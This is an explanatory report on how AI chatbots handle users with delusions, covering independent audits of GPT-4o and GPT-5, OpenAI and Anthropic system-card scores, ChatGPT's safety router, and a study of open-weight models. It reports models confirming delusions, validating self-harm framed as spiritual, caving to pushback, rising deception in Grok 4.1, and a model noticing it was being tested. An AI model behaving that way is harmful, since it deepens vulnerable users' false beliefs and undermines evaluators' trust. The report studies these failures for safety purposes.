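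Kirgis and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. That slightly overstates their result, because GPT-5's sycophancy score of 0.78 is weighted by strength. Every instance counts for at least 1, so there were at most 78 instances per 100 replies, and fewer if any were moderate or strong. The human graders also agreed poorly about sycophancy. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected from chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20 for sycophancy and 0.48 for delusion reinforcement. The remaining delusion reinforcement is more worrying, and the graders' evidence for it is better. GPT-5 scored 1.06 on it, higher than on sycophancy.

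Kirgis and colleagues found that delusion reinforcement fell by 85 percent from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the models were tested through the API, which programmers use. They saw no sign that ChatGPT's router operates when GPT-4o is used this way. Safeguards in the app therefore can't account for the drop, so GPT-5 itself must have behaved better on these prompts.

GPT-4o, in contrast, did much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. OpenAI presents both versions as the same model. The team lists several possible reasons for the gap, including different system prompts, filters and fine-tuning. ChatGPT could also have routed some messages sent to GPT-4o to another model, in which case the ChatGPT results understate the difference between the two models being compared.

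GPT-5's advantage also depended on the subject. It behaved fairly consistently on conspiracies and on mania and psychosis, but in open-ended intellectual exploration it came much closer to GPT-4o. These conversations start with no sign of illness for the model to react to. If OpenAI's retraining had taught the model to recognize a crisis rather than to stay grounded on any topic, the old behavior would be likely to return here. A handful of conversations can't establish that the retraining suppressed the behavior only in some settings, but they are the audit's best hint of it.

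In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had similar rates of delusion reinforcement and escalation for the first few turns of a conversation, then diverged sharply in the second half. GPT-4o referred users to help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that. One assistant noted that it had calmed a manic user and recommended professional help, then began to escalate rapidly after about turn seven. GPT-5 made more referrals as the conversation went on, which makes more sense if the user is getting worse.

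GPT-5 could miss implausible details even when it behaved well. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call the 988 crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital. GPT-5 replied encouragingly at every stage. Such replies score well on the rubric, but an attentive person might have wondered how the user could keep typing throughout.

The audit left out some conditions that matter in real cases. Its conversations stopped at 20 turns and took place in ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept earlier sessions from influencing the results. It also used a simulated user, instructed to act out the beginnings of a delusion, rather than a person with a real one.

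### The reversal between August and October

Kirgis and colleagues report the most telling result for OpenAI's October update, though they present it mainly as a warning about audits. They compared their API results from early October with Spiral-Bench's results from mid-August on the same 14 openings, using GPT-5's grades for both. In August, GPT-5 Instant showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive. By October, positive behavior clearly outweighed negative.

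The model's API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", had not changed, but it refers to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so a new snapshot is the obvious explanation for the change. A shift in the simulated user or the grading would also have changed GPT-4o's API results, but those were about the same in both months.

The timing fits the October 3 update well, but the team dates its tests only to "early October", so some conversations may have come before the update. OpenAI could also have made other changes in September. Still, outsiders using different prompts and a different rubric found a large improvement over almost the same interval as OpenAI did, so the jump from 27 to 92 percent is unlikely to be only a product of how OpenAI selected its test cases. However, the prompts were public by then, and neither OpenAI nor the auditors can rule out that similar conversations were used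 in training.

The August result seems to contradict Spiral-Bench's own ranking, in which GPT-5 came first. The most likely explanation is that the ranking used a different version of GPT-5, since OpenAI offers programmers a main version separately from the chat snapshot. If so, the GPT-5 that ranked first in August was not the one most people were talking to in ChatGPT.

### The scores since October 2025

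OpenAI now tests each new model on mental health and emotional reliance before release, and publishes the scores in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. It has not scored delusions separately, even in October 2025. The mental health score combines isolated delusions, psychosis and mania, so a model could do very well by recognizing mania, which is often easy to spot, while still agreeing with a calm person's single false belief.

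The sequence of OpenAI system cards begins with *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November. Instant models reply quickly, while Thinking models are OpenAI's reasoning models. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, followed in December. *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) came out in March, and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out two days later. *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) followed in April and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) in May.

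OpenAI often retests older models when it releases a new one. The table gives each model's first score in these documents and its latest retest score, if it has one. Each score is the percentage of replies that were acceptable.

| Model | Mental health, first score | Mental health, latest retest | Emotional reliance, first score | Emotional reliance, latest retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 15 | 27.3 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 68.8 |
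| GPT-5 Instant, October 3 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3 | 81.8 | 94.5 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6 | – | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 91.5 | 97.5 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
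| GPT-5.5 | 98.1 | – | 98.1 | – |

The retests show why it is risky to compare scores down a column. The August 15 snapshot scored 18 points higher on emotional reliance in the second of two documents published 16 days apart, although the model had not changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores across cards. Comparisons within a single card are safer.

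By that stricter standard, the October gain lasted, apart from an early drop. In the November card, the October snapshot of GPT-5 Instant scored 94.4 percent on mental health, and its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 88.3 percent. OpenAI called this a slight regression, but the failure rate had more than doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 percent. Early measurements on live users weakly suggested a small improvement instead. OpenAI had designed the new model to be more conversational, though it did not name that as the cause of the regression. A month later, GPT-5.2 Instant scored higher than the October snapshot.

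The same card shows that the October fix did not cover the whole model family. GPT-5 Thinking passed only 46.6 percent of the mental health test, while the retrained Instant model passed 94.4 percent. Longer reasoning evidently did not prevent bad replies by itself, which was awkward for OpenAI because it planned to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI brought its Thinking models up to a similar level over the next two releases, which suggests that the method works on more than one model but has to be applied to each.

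OpenAI changed the test in March 2026. Until then it had mostly replayed conversations, typically very long ones that contained bad replies from earlier models, and graded only the new model's final answer. In the new test, another model plays the user and adapts to what the tested model writes. The tested model's early mistakes can now lead to worse ones, but it no longer has to continue from another model's bad replies. The new test was harder for GPT-5.1 Instant, whose mental health score dropped from 88.3 to 83.2 percent, and easier for GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

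OpenAI introduced the new test, which it described as more rigorous, partly because models were scoring close to the maximum on the old one. But GPT-5.2 Instant scored 100 percent on the new test in the first results OpenAI published. Since this older model already has a perfect score, the test can show whether newer models have gotten worse, but not whether they have improved or where they remain weak.

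The new scores are also based on individual messages, which makes them look better than scores based on whole conversations would. In 50 conversations with 20 replies each, a score of 98.5 percent would mean that 15 of the 1,000 replies broke the rules. Those 15 could all come from one conversation, or they could be spread over 15 conversations, so that nearly a third of the simulated users received one. OpenAI does not report which is closer to the truth.

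For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added an estimate based on ordinary use. It took a representative sample of conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results automatically. The rate of replies graded unacceptable on mental health fell by half, from 54 per million for the old model to 27 per million for the new one.

Those percentages are so high mainly because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 100 messages per million show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Compared with that number, 27 bad replies per million does not seem negligible. The two figures come from different models, periods and detection methods, so dividing one by the other would not give a real failure rate. But the comparison shows that a percentage close to 100 is weak evidence about how the model responds to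 people at risk. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to catch large regressions, and in the GPT-5.5 card it calls the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

These later figures at least describe the models rather than the safeguards around them. The traffic estimates exclude the other layers of protection, and OpenAI says it tests the base model without system-level safeguards. High scores under those conditions are evidence that external safeguards do not explain all of the improvement.

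The mental health scores are much weaker evidence for a general change. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI warns that its tests for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) come from the same data as the training, so they don't show how the model handles new attacks. It says its cybersecurity tests do not overlap with the training data. OpenAI doesn't say whether its mental health tests overlap with it, so a score of 99.5 percent could mean that the model learned to stay grounded or that it was trained on very similar conversations.

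In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi raises a different objection, that the mental health scores record only whether a reply violated OpenAI's policy, when it matters more whether the reply helped or harmed the user. Policy violations are a reasonable stand-in for delusion reinforcement, since the Model Spec rules out affirming delusional beliefs, but they are a poor measure of what happens next, such as whether the user calls a doctor or looks for a more agreeable chatbot.

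OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across its safety evaluations. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes solid gains on the health benchmarks and notes that the simulated conversations still measure compliance with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations in which the model can recognize the danger only from the whole exchange. Delusions often build up this way, one plausible step at a time, but OpenAI designed these tests for self-harm and violence.

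## What do routing and other safeguards around the model add?

The scores in OpenAI's system cards are for its models without the safeguards used in ChatGPT. Since September 2025, a router has sent some users' messages to a different model, and since May 2026 the model answering a user can receive notes about danger signs in earlier conversations. These safeguards could make ChatGPT safer even if no model changed. OpenAI has published little about how well its router works. University researchers ran the most informative experiment on this kind of safeguard, using other developers' models.

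### How the router works

GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a quick chat model and a slower reasoning model, depending on the conversation. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to use routing for safety too, by sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models whichever model the user had picked. Its example was conversations with "signs of acute distress." OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

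When testing started later that month, OpenAI described the trigger more broadly. In the statement Willison reproduced, Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics" and said the replacement could be a reasoning model or a GPT-5 model designed for such conversations. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT doesn't notify users of the switch, so they find out only if they ask which model is answering. Users also spotted a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" among the replacements.

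The switch lasts for only one message, so the user's chosen model then continues the conversation with the replacement's answer in its context. A firm answer might keep later replies firm, or the chosen model might drift back to agreeing with the user. OpenAI's announcements don't address this.

On October 3, OpenAI began rolling out the retrained GPT-5 Instant and routing sensitive messages to it instead of GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI said Instant now handled them "just as well" and answered faster. OpenAI's scores from November suggest that Instant did far better, since Thinking passed only about half as many cases on the mental health test. If those scores are a fair guide, the router in its first days sent distressed people to a model that was better than the default but still failed more than half of the hard cases. Thinking's extra reasoning may have helped little in itself, since DelusionEval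 later found that reasoning had only a small effect.

The October change also meant that routing could help fewer people. Anyone using GPT-5 Instant already had the model the router would choose, unless the router used a special variant of it. Routing still made a difference for people who had picked an older model such as GPT-4o.

### Complaints and the December rollback

Many subscribers resented the switching. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose the model that suits their work and their tolerance for risk. OpenAI's Reddit post inviting questions about GPT-5.1 drew more than 1,200 comments within hours. According to The Decoder, many of the complaints concerned the safety router.

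Lex (2025), a ChatGPT user, tried to work out what triggered the router in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which examined 48 exchanges using technical records of which model wrote each reply. When Lex asked ChatGPT to condense its last answer, the model Lex had selected replied. When Lex made the same request with a word of praise and the chatbot's pet name, "gpt-5-chat-safety" replied. The evidence is thin because it comes from one angry user's chats on one day, and the two requests came at different points in the conversation. But it suggests that affection could trigger the router even without distress.

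Even a good detector would produce many false alarms. By OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, at most 900 messages per million show possible signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts or heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If a detector caught 90 percent of these and wrongly flagged 1 percent of all other messages, then in a million messages it would flag about 810 correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake, or roughly twelve false alarms for every real case.

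On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, to the Thinking model, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. These users would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, released that day, unless they selected reasoning themselves. The notes present the change as giving users more choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, adds that the change ended the forwarding of messages that showed psychological distress. OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

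The change also had commercial reasons. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because people didn't want to wait for a reasoning model. The router was also expensive, because it raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1 percent to 7 percent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* also describes the change as a way to save money. After GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* again described automatic switching from Instant to Thinking, but for complex tasks.

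The rollback suggests that OpenAI saw safety routing as a way to compensate for a weakness in its default model, and thought retraining had made the routing unnecessary for hundreds of millions of people. If so, their safety now depends on the reliability of scores from OpenAI's own mental health test, which may overlap with its training data.

### Why nobody outside can measure it

A router can help only with the messages it catches. In a hypothetical example, the model the user chose replies badly to 40 of every 100 delusional messages, and the model the router switches to replies badly to 10. If the router catches 60 of the 100, bad replies fall from 40 to 22. If it catches 20, they fall only to 34. The same router might catch messages from a terrified man who says that planes are stealing his thoughts but miss those from a cheerful man who has spent three weeks on a formula he believes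 will break the internet, because the second man shows no distress.

OpenAI hasn't published what share of delusional messages its router catches, or how much better the replies are from the model it switches to. In its October 2025 announcement, it listed re-routing among its measures but gave no separate figure for it. It could get one without putting anybody at risk by having both the original model and the replacement answer a sample of flagged messages, grading both answers, and showing the user only the safer one.

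Outsiders can't do the same because they don't know what triggers the router, and OpenAI can change the trigger at any time. They also have to test by hand in the app and work out which model wrote each reply. If a reply improves, they may not be able to tell whether the router switched models or the chosen model itself did better.

### Safety summaries, reminders and contacts

OpenAI has published more about a later safeguard, called safety summaries. A model that starts each chat afresh will miss a worrying pattern that is visible only across several chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the summaries as short notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists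 advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long.

OpenAI also trained its models to use these notes and to notice warning signs that build up within one conversation, so the update combines a safeguard with retraining. The company reported these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
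|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI left out the underlying rates, as it did with the clinicians' ratings in October 2025. It also built the tests around difficult cases, so they don't show how often the update helps in ordinary use.

Both columns concern violence or self-injury, because OpenAI limited the work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It named biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not delusions. The work would cover the man who thinks his upstairs neighbor reads his mind if he talked about attacking the neighbor. It probably wouldn't cover him if he only logged the knocks on the pipes every night and stopped speaking to his sister, even though the chatbot might be strengthening his belief.

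Extending the summaries to delusions would take some care. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary listed a neighbor's harassment as a fact when the user only believed it was happening, it would carry the delusion into the next conversation.

Two other safeguards don't change the model's replies. Break reminders, already in place by September 2025, might interrupt a spiral, but they appear regardless of what the user and the chatbot are discussing. In *An update on our mental health-related work*, published in February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user may need support. The user has to choose that person in advance, and someone whose delusion involves their family may not want to. OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of either measure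 on delusions.

### Matched conversations with and without a delusion

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) publicly tested a similar safeguard. It examined whether a chatbot that responds well to a distressed person still does so when the distress is tied to a delusion, and whether extra instructions help if it doesn't.

They started from 40 published accounts of people whose delusions had grown in conversation with chatbots, including news reports, court filings and clinical case reports. They had a language model create 30 fictional users from these accounts, and a co-author with clinical training checked that the profiles were plausible. Ten of the users believed they were in a real relationship with the chatbot, eleven that it was conscious, and nine that they had a divine mission or were uncovering hidden truths.

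Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, played each user for 16 turns. The conversation began with small talk, moved through mild and moderate distress, and ended with four turns in which the user hinted at self-harm, suicide or harming someone else. The team ran each user with and without the delusion, keeping the life story, opening and schedule of distress the same, so that worse results in the delusional version could be attributed to the delusion rather than to a general weakness in handling distress. The team also varied how quickly the distress grew, but this made no detectable difference to the average results.

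Altogether they generated 4,200 conversations with six models. Two were proprietary, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OLMo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba, and two sizes of Meta's Llama. A judge model scored each reply for confirming the delusion, enabling harm and urging the user to seek help. Its scores agreed well with human annotators' scores, and using a second judge model led to the same main conclusions.

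With only a minimal system prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of turns. The larger Llama did so in 41 percent, and the other three open-weight models in 53 to 61 percent. The measure is strict because it also counts replies that carry on without endorsing or questioning the belief. In the versions without a delusion, all six models stayed below 6 percent.

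The next table covers the last four turns, when the user was in most danger. The confirmation score runs from 0 to 2.

| Model | Delusion confirmation | Replies urging help, no delusion | Replies urging help, delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.02 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.36 | 63% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.08 | 42% | 12% |
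| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.21 | 29% | 6% |

OLMo and Qwen were already unreliable with distressed users, and they did much worse when the user was also delusional. The delusional messages contained at least as many words associated with suicide as the matched messages without delusions, so the danger was still visible. But a user who described self-injury as a spiritual discipline could be praised for it, while the same user without the delusion was urgently asked to call someone.

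Aquilina and colleagues think that such failures accumulate, a buildup they call "narrative debt." In a smaller sample, they counted how many replies in a row had accepted the user's premises. Longer runs were associated with fewer attempts to get the user help in delusional conversations, but with slightly more in the matched conversations. But the figures pool all six models, so the pattern may partly arise because models that accept delusions more often also intervene less often.

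### Eight ways of preparing a reply

The researchers then tried to repair the four open-weight models without retraining them. In most repairs, the model first read the conversation and wrote an assessment, advice or a summary. The software added this text to the system prompt before the model replied. The researchers left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because early checks showed the repairs hardly changed their already high scores.

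The table gives averages for the four models. The two columns on urging users to seek help cover only the last four turns, while the other two cover the whole conversation. Harm enablement is also scored from 0 to 2.

| What the model did before replying | Delusion confirmation | Harm enablement, delusion | Urging help, no delusion | Urging help, delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.88 | 0.49 | 47% | 36% |
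| Wrote advice on how to reply | 0.88 | 0.50 | 46% | 34% |
| Assessed distress | 0.83 | 0.45 | 58% | 38% |
| Assessed distress and wrote advice | 0.75 | 0.39 | 58% | 43% |
| Assessed delusion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 47% | 39% |
| Assessed delusion and wrote advice | 0.60 | 0.33 | 58% | 45% |
| Followed a fixed instruction to be careful | 0.75 | 0.40 | 53% | 40% |
| Summarized the conversation | 0.94 | 0.57 | 41% | 28% |

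When models were told to assess distress, they urged users without delusions to get help in 58 percent of replies instead of 47. The figure barely changed when a delusion was present. The models were already detecting the distress. In the last four turns, they rated it at the highest level on their scale in at least 88 percent of delusional turns, nearly as often as in the matched conversations. The instruction therefore directed them to something they had already detected and did not prompt them to challenge the belief.

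Adding advice to the distress assessment helped somewhat, but the advice was usually generic. Only 3.7 percent of the recommendations for delusional conversations contained any term related to delusions. In one case, the user hadn't eaten for three days and described his body as a shell waiting for the chatbot's next line. The smaller Llama correctly classified him as distressed and generated advice to listen and validate his emotions. It then replied that he shouldn't worry about physical hunger. Validating emotions is reasonable with a grieving person, but this user expressed his feeling and his false belief in the same sentence, and the model validated both.

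Delusion confirmation fell by a statistically significant amount only when the model assessed the user's beliefs for delusion and then wrote itself advice on how to respond. One simulated user believed God wanted her to remove her mother from a care facility. Without this preparation, Qwen called her a guardian and encouraged her. With it, Qwen classified the belief as a spiritual delusion and advised itself to acknowledge her distress without supporting the belief. It then urged her to talk to a mental health professional before doing anything irreversible.

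Even so, the average confirmation score fell only from 0.88 to 0.60, while the two proprietary models averaged 0.03 without any such help. The repaired models also became more dismissive of users' emotions.

The results depended heavily on whether a model could spot a delusion. OLMo missed 80 percent of the delusional turns. The smaller Llama missed only 9 percent but raised false alarms on 62 percent of the turns without a delusion. When a worried daughter wanted to try sage and lavender oil in place of her mother's hospital medication, the smaller Llama labeled this a spiritual delusion and asked about her reasons. Two models did much better. The larger Llama missed 16 percent and raised false alarms on 11 percent, while Qwen missed 21 percent and raised false alarms on 3 percent.

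The test also made detection easier than it would be in practice. The prompt asked the model to choose between no delusion and three kinds of delusion, the same three that the researchers had given their simulated users. It had no category for a man's belief that his neighbor is reading his mind. A safeguard can be as narrow as training if its designers list only the delusions they expect.

Summarizing the conversation made matters worse. The researchers suggest that the model repeated the delusion in its summary, which then became part of its instructions. OpenAI's safety summaries are different because a specially trained model writes them and includes only danger signs. Still, the result supports the worry that a careless note could carry a delusion forward.

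Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between repairs. The simulated user reacted to each reply, so a good early answer could lead to an easier conversation later, and by the end the models were no longer responding to the same messages. The scores therefore combine the effects of the instructions and of the different conversations they produced. That combined measure may be more useful to a developer choosing a safeguard, but it leaves unclear how much the instructions improved any single reply.

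### A safer product with the same model inside

The four open-weight models were the same in all eight conditions. A company that added the delusion assessment to a chatbot built on one of them could truthfully report about a third less delusion confirmation, even though the model's own tendency to confirm delusions hadn't changed. If the company dropped the assessment to save money or speed up replies, the old rate would presumably return. The assessment limits the behavior from outside the model, and it may be well worth having for a user in trouble.

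ChatGPT's router is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's low rate of confirming delusions, because the test used a minimal system prompt and no added assessment. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the proprietary models learned from examples that reward comforting a person without endorsing the belief, but neither company has released the training data that would confirm this. Size alone doesn't account for the gap, since the larger Llama has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and still confirmed delusions in 41 percent of turns. A change in the model explains the result better than safeguards around it do, at least for three well-publicized kinds of delusion and conversations of 16 turns.

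The December rollback removed ChatGPT's router for free users but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users also got GPT-5.2 Instant as their default that day, so the rollback doesn't provide the missing comparison of ChatGPT with and without the safeguard. Even OpenAI's own before-and-after figures would mix the effect of losing the router with the effect of the new model.

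## What have other developers done, and what do their results show?

Anthropic has tested Claude with and without a safeguard, a comparison that is missing for ChatGPT's router, but the test covered suicide and self-harm, not delusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes simulated long conversations with users at risk. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout the conversation in 60 percent of cases without a system prompt, and in 94 percent with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The margins of error are 14 and 7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

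People who use claude.ai get the benefit of that prompt, but those who use the same model through another company's app get it only if that company adds something similar, which Anthropic encourages. Much of the protection on this subject is outside the model. Anthropic's evidence on delusions comes from other tests.

### What Anthropic changed

In *Protecting the wellbeing of our users*, published in December 2025, Anthropic said it uses reinforcement learning during post-training to reward appropriate answers in sensitive conversations. It decides what counts as appropriate partly from people's feedback on how Claude should act and partly from data that reflect Anthropic's own view of Claude's ideal character.

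User feedback can favor sycophantic responses, and thumbs-up ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Anthropic studied about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for cases in which Claude might have disempowered people. The Decoder reports that the people affected rated these conversations positively at first. Training on such ratings alone would therefore reward the behavior the developer wants to prevent.

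Anthropic's measures outside the model itself include a system prompt with guidance on sensitive conversations and a classifier that scans claude.ai chats for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. When the classifier finds them, a banner appears with helplines and other human support. The banner doesn't change Claude's reply, and a man who thinks his neighbor reads his mind would probably not see it unless he also mentioned hurting himself. Anthropic also requires claude.ai users to be at least 18.

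Some of Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers switch a conversation to another Claude model, somewhat like ChatGPT's router. But the triggers Anthropic describes are cybersecurity, biology and AI research, not signs of distress or delusion.

### Fresh conversations and inherited ones

Anthropic tests for delusion reinforcement by having one Claude model play a user over dozens of exchanges and another grade the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85 percent lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and "encouragement of user delusion." Anthropic published relative scores, so readers can't work out how many conversations showed either behavior. Anthropic had previously considered Opus 4.1's rate of sycophancy very low.

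Anthropic also replayed real conversations that users had with older Claude models and shared through the feedback button. The table compares the two kinds of test.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of delusion, fresh conversations | Baseline | 70–85% lower | 70–85% lower | 70–85% lower |
| Changed course, old conversations with possible sycophancy | – | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |
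| Appropriate replies on suicide and self-harm, fresh conversations | 56% | 86% | 78% | – |
| Appropriate replies on suicide and self-harm, old conversations | 36% | 91% | 73% | – |

A fresh conversation tests whether Claude starts to go along with a user, while a replayed one tests whether it can stop. If the man with the noisy pipes opens a new chat, a sensible first answer makes a sensible second one easier. In a replayed chat, Claude might read forty messages in which it has apparently already agreed that the neighbor is listening to the man's thoughts. Anthropic compares changing course at that point to steering a ship that is already moving.

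Opus 4.5 could change direction mid-conversation, since it replied appropriately in 91 percent of the old conversations about suicide and self-harm. Perhaps a message about suicide gives the model a clear reason to change direction, while a flattering conversation may never contain an obvious warning sign. That would fit narrow suppression, in which training taught the model to act on clear danger signs more than to stay accurate whatever it had said before.

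Anthropic ran the sycophancy test on a broad set of old conversations, without selecting those with bad replies. Some may have needed no correction, so the 10 percent figure does not imply a 90 percent failure rate. Many of the conversations also probably had nothing to do with delusions.

Comparisons among the three new models are safer. Haiku 4.5 changed course almost four times as often as Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to training that emphasized pushback in Haiku, which its testers sometimes found excessive. The company reduced pushback in Opus 4.5 and thinks this probably explains Opus's lower score. If so, a decision about how pleasant the model should be in ordinary use also made it worse at getting out of a bad conversation, an effect that barely showed up in fresh conversations.

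### Newer Claude models

Anthropic has continued to report lower sycophancy in its newer models, and it found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was also slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. It voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, which makes the drop in sycophancy harder to interpret.

Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, was less sycophantic overall than its predecessors, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic defines encouragement of delusion as extreme sycophancy "involving broader disconnection from reality." The scores for this measure appear only in a chart, and Anthropic describes them, along with the other measures it doesn't single out, as broadly similar to those of other recent models. The claimed improvement therefore concerns praise, agreement and excessive apology,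 not delusions.

Even a real change in delusion reinforcement might barely affect these scores. The audit has about 4,100 sessions on subjects including computer use, fraud and weapons, and the judge model scores nearly every session for nearly every fault. If 50 of the sessions involved a possible delusion, and a new model scored 5 out of 10 in each of them where the old one had scored 1, the average over all sessions would rise by only about 0.05 points. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models and are hard to interpret in absolute terms.

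Anthropic also lists very long interactions among the audit's blind spots. In separate tests of harmful requests, its reviewers noticed that the model sometimes loosened a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. A chatbot that contradicts a false belief at message 10 and goes along with it at message 60 would be making the same kind of mistake, though those tests weren't about delusions.

On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 60 percent without a system prompt, compared with 86 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic revises its tests regularly, so the scores may not be comparable. Some of the decline could still be real, because Anthropic reported regressions on this subject in Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it addressed largely by editing the claude.ai system prompt. It edited the prompt again for Fable 5.1 to stop Claude from describing self-harm as an effective way of coping. Anthropic's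 *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

The most encouraging evidence that training can reduce sycophancy across subjects comes from ordinary relationship advice. Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7, which was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when people asked about their relationships. Sycophancy also fell on subjects the new data didn't target. Anthropic may have changed other things between the two models, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement.

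Opus 4.7 did less well on some measures. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news item about the model's system card, reports that Anthropic's expert testers found it prone to giving in when users pushed back. Its sycophancy score in the automated audit was very close to those of earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models. Someone convinced of a delusion is likely to push back, so giving in under pressure may be the more relevant weakness.

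### Grok became more agreeable

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported a change in the opposite direction. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, includes a test of sycophancy and a test of deception, which puts 1,000 questions to the model to see whether it reports its beliefs faithfully when pressed to lie. xAI found that training for honesty reduced deception, and it used this training in Grok 4.1.

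The new model still did worse than Grok 4 on both tests. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* gives the deception rate as 0.43 for Grok 4 and 0.49 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. Sycophancy rose from 0.07 to 0.19 with reasoning and, as Gizmodo also noted, to 0.23 without it. xAI's finding about honesty training can still be true, because the training may have made Grok 4.1 more honest than it would otherwise have been, while other changes in the same update had a larger effect in the other direction.

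One of those changes may have been a warmer manner. Grok 4.1 took the top places on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, and xAI publicized its sympathetic reply to someone who missed their cat. The Decoder suggests that greater empathy may bring more sycophancy, much as Anthropic suspected of Opus 4.5. Both rose in this one update, which can't establish that one caused the other but does show that newer models don't automatically become less sycophantic.

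The company now publishes its model cards under the name SpaceXAI. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* again include a sycophancy test. The mental health section of each card contains only one test, which checks whether the model refuses requests related to self-harm, and neither card lists a test for delusions. A refusal test is unsuitable for many delusional conversations. The man who logs the knocks on his pipes, for example, is asking for agreement, and his request contains nothing a model would ordinarily refuse.

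Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, barred people under 18 from open-ended chat in November 2025. This may protect teenagers, but it does not change the replies adults receive and provides no measurement of delusion reinforcement.

### Nine models with the same simulated users

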